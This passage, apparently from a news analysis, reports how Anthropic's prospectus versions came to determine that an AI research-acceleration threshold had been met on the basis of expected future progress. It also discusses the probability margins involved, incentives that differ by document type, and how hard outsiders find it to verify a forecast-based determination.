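Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its verdict changed over successive versions of its prospectus. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. The 10 November version contained the new determination and dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

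One day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card concerns a single model, while Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

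Counting expected growth makes a large difference when the estimate is already near the cut-off. If the speed-up grew by 10% from 1.9, with the same uncertainty, the probability that it exceeded 2 would rise from 37% to 61%. With 20% growth, it would be about 80%. Counting this growth works like a margin, and it suits this threshold because faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a better model.

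The type of document may also have influenced the verdict. A prospectus warns investors about risks, and a company can be sued for leaving risks out, so Anthropic had a reason there to prefer a false alarm to a missed crossing. In a risk report for a model it wants to keep using, its commercial incentive is closer to the reverse. No public evidence shows that these incentives affected the outcome, and the October evidence was strong enough to justify the change on its own.

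A determination based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check than one based on benchmarks. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them publicly. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models it has in mind or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and promised further reports.
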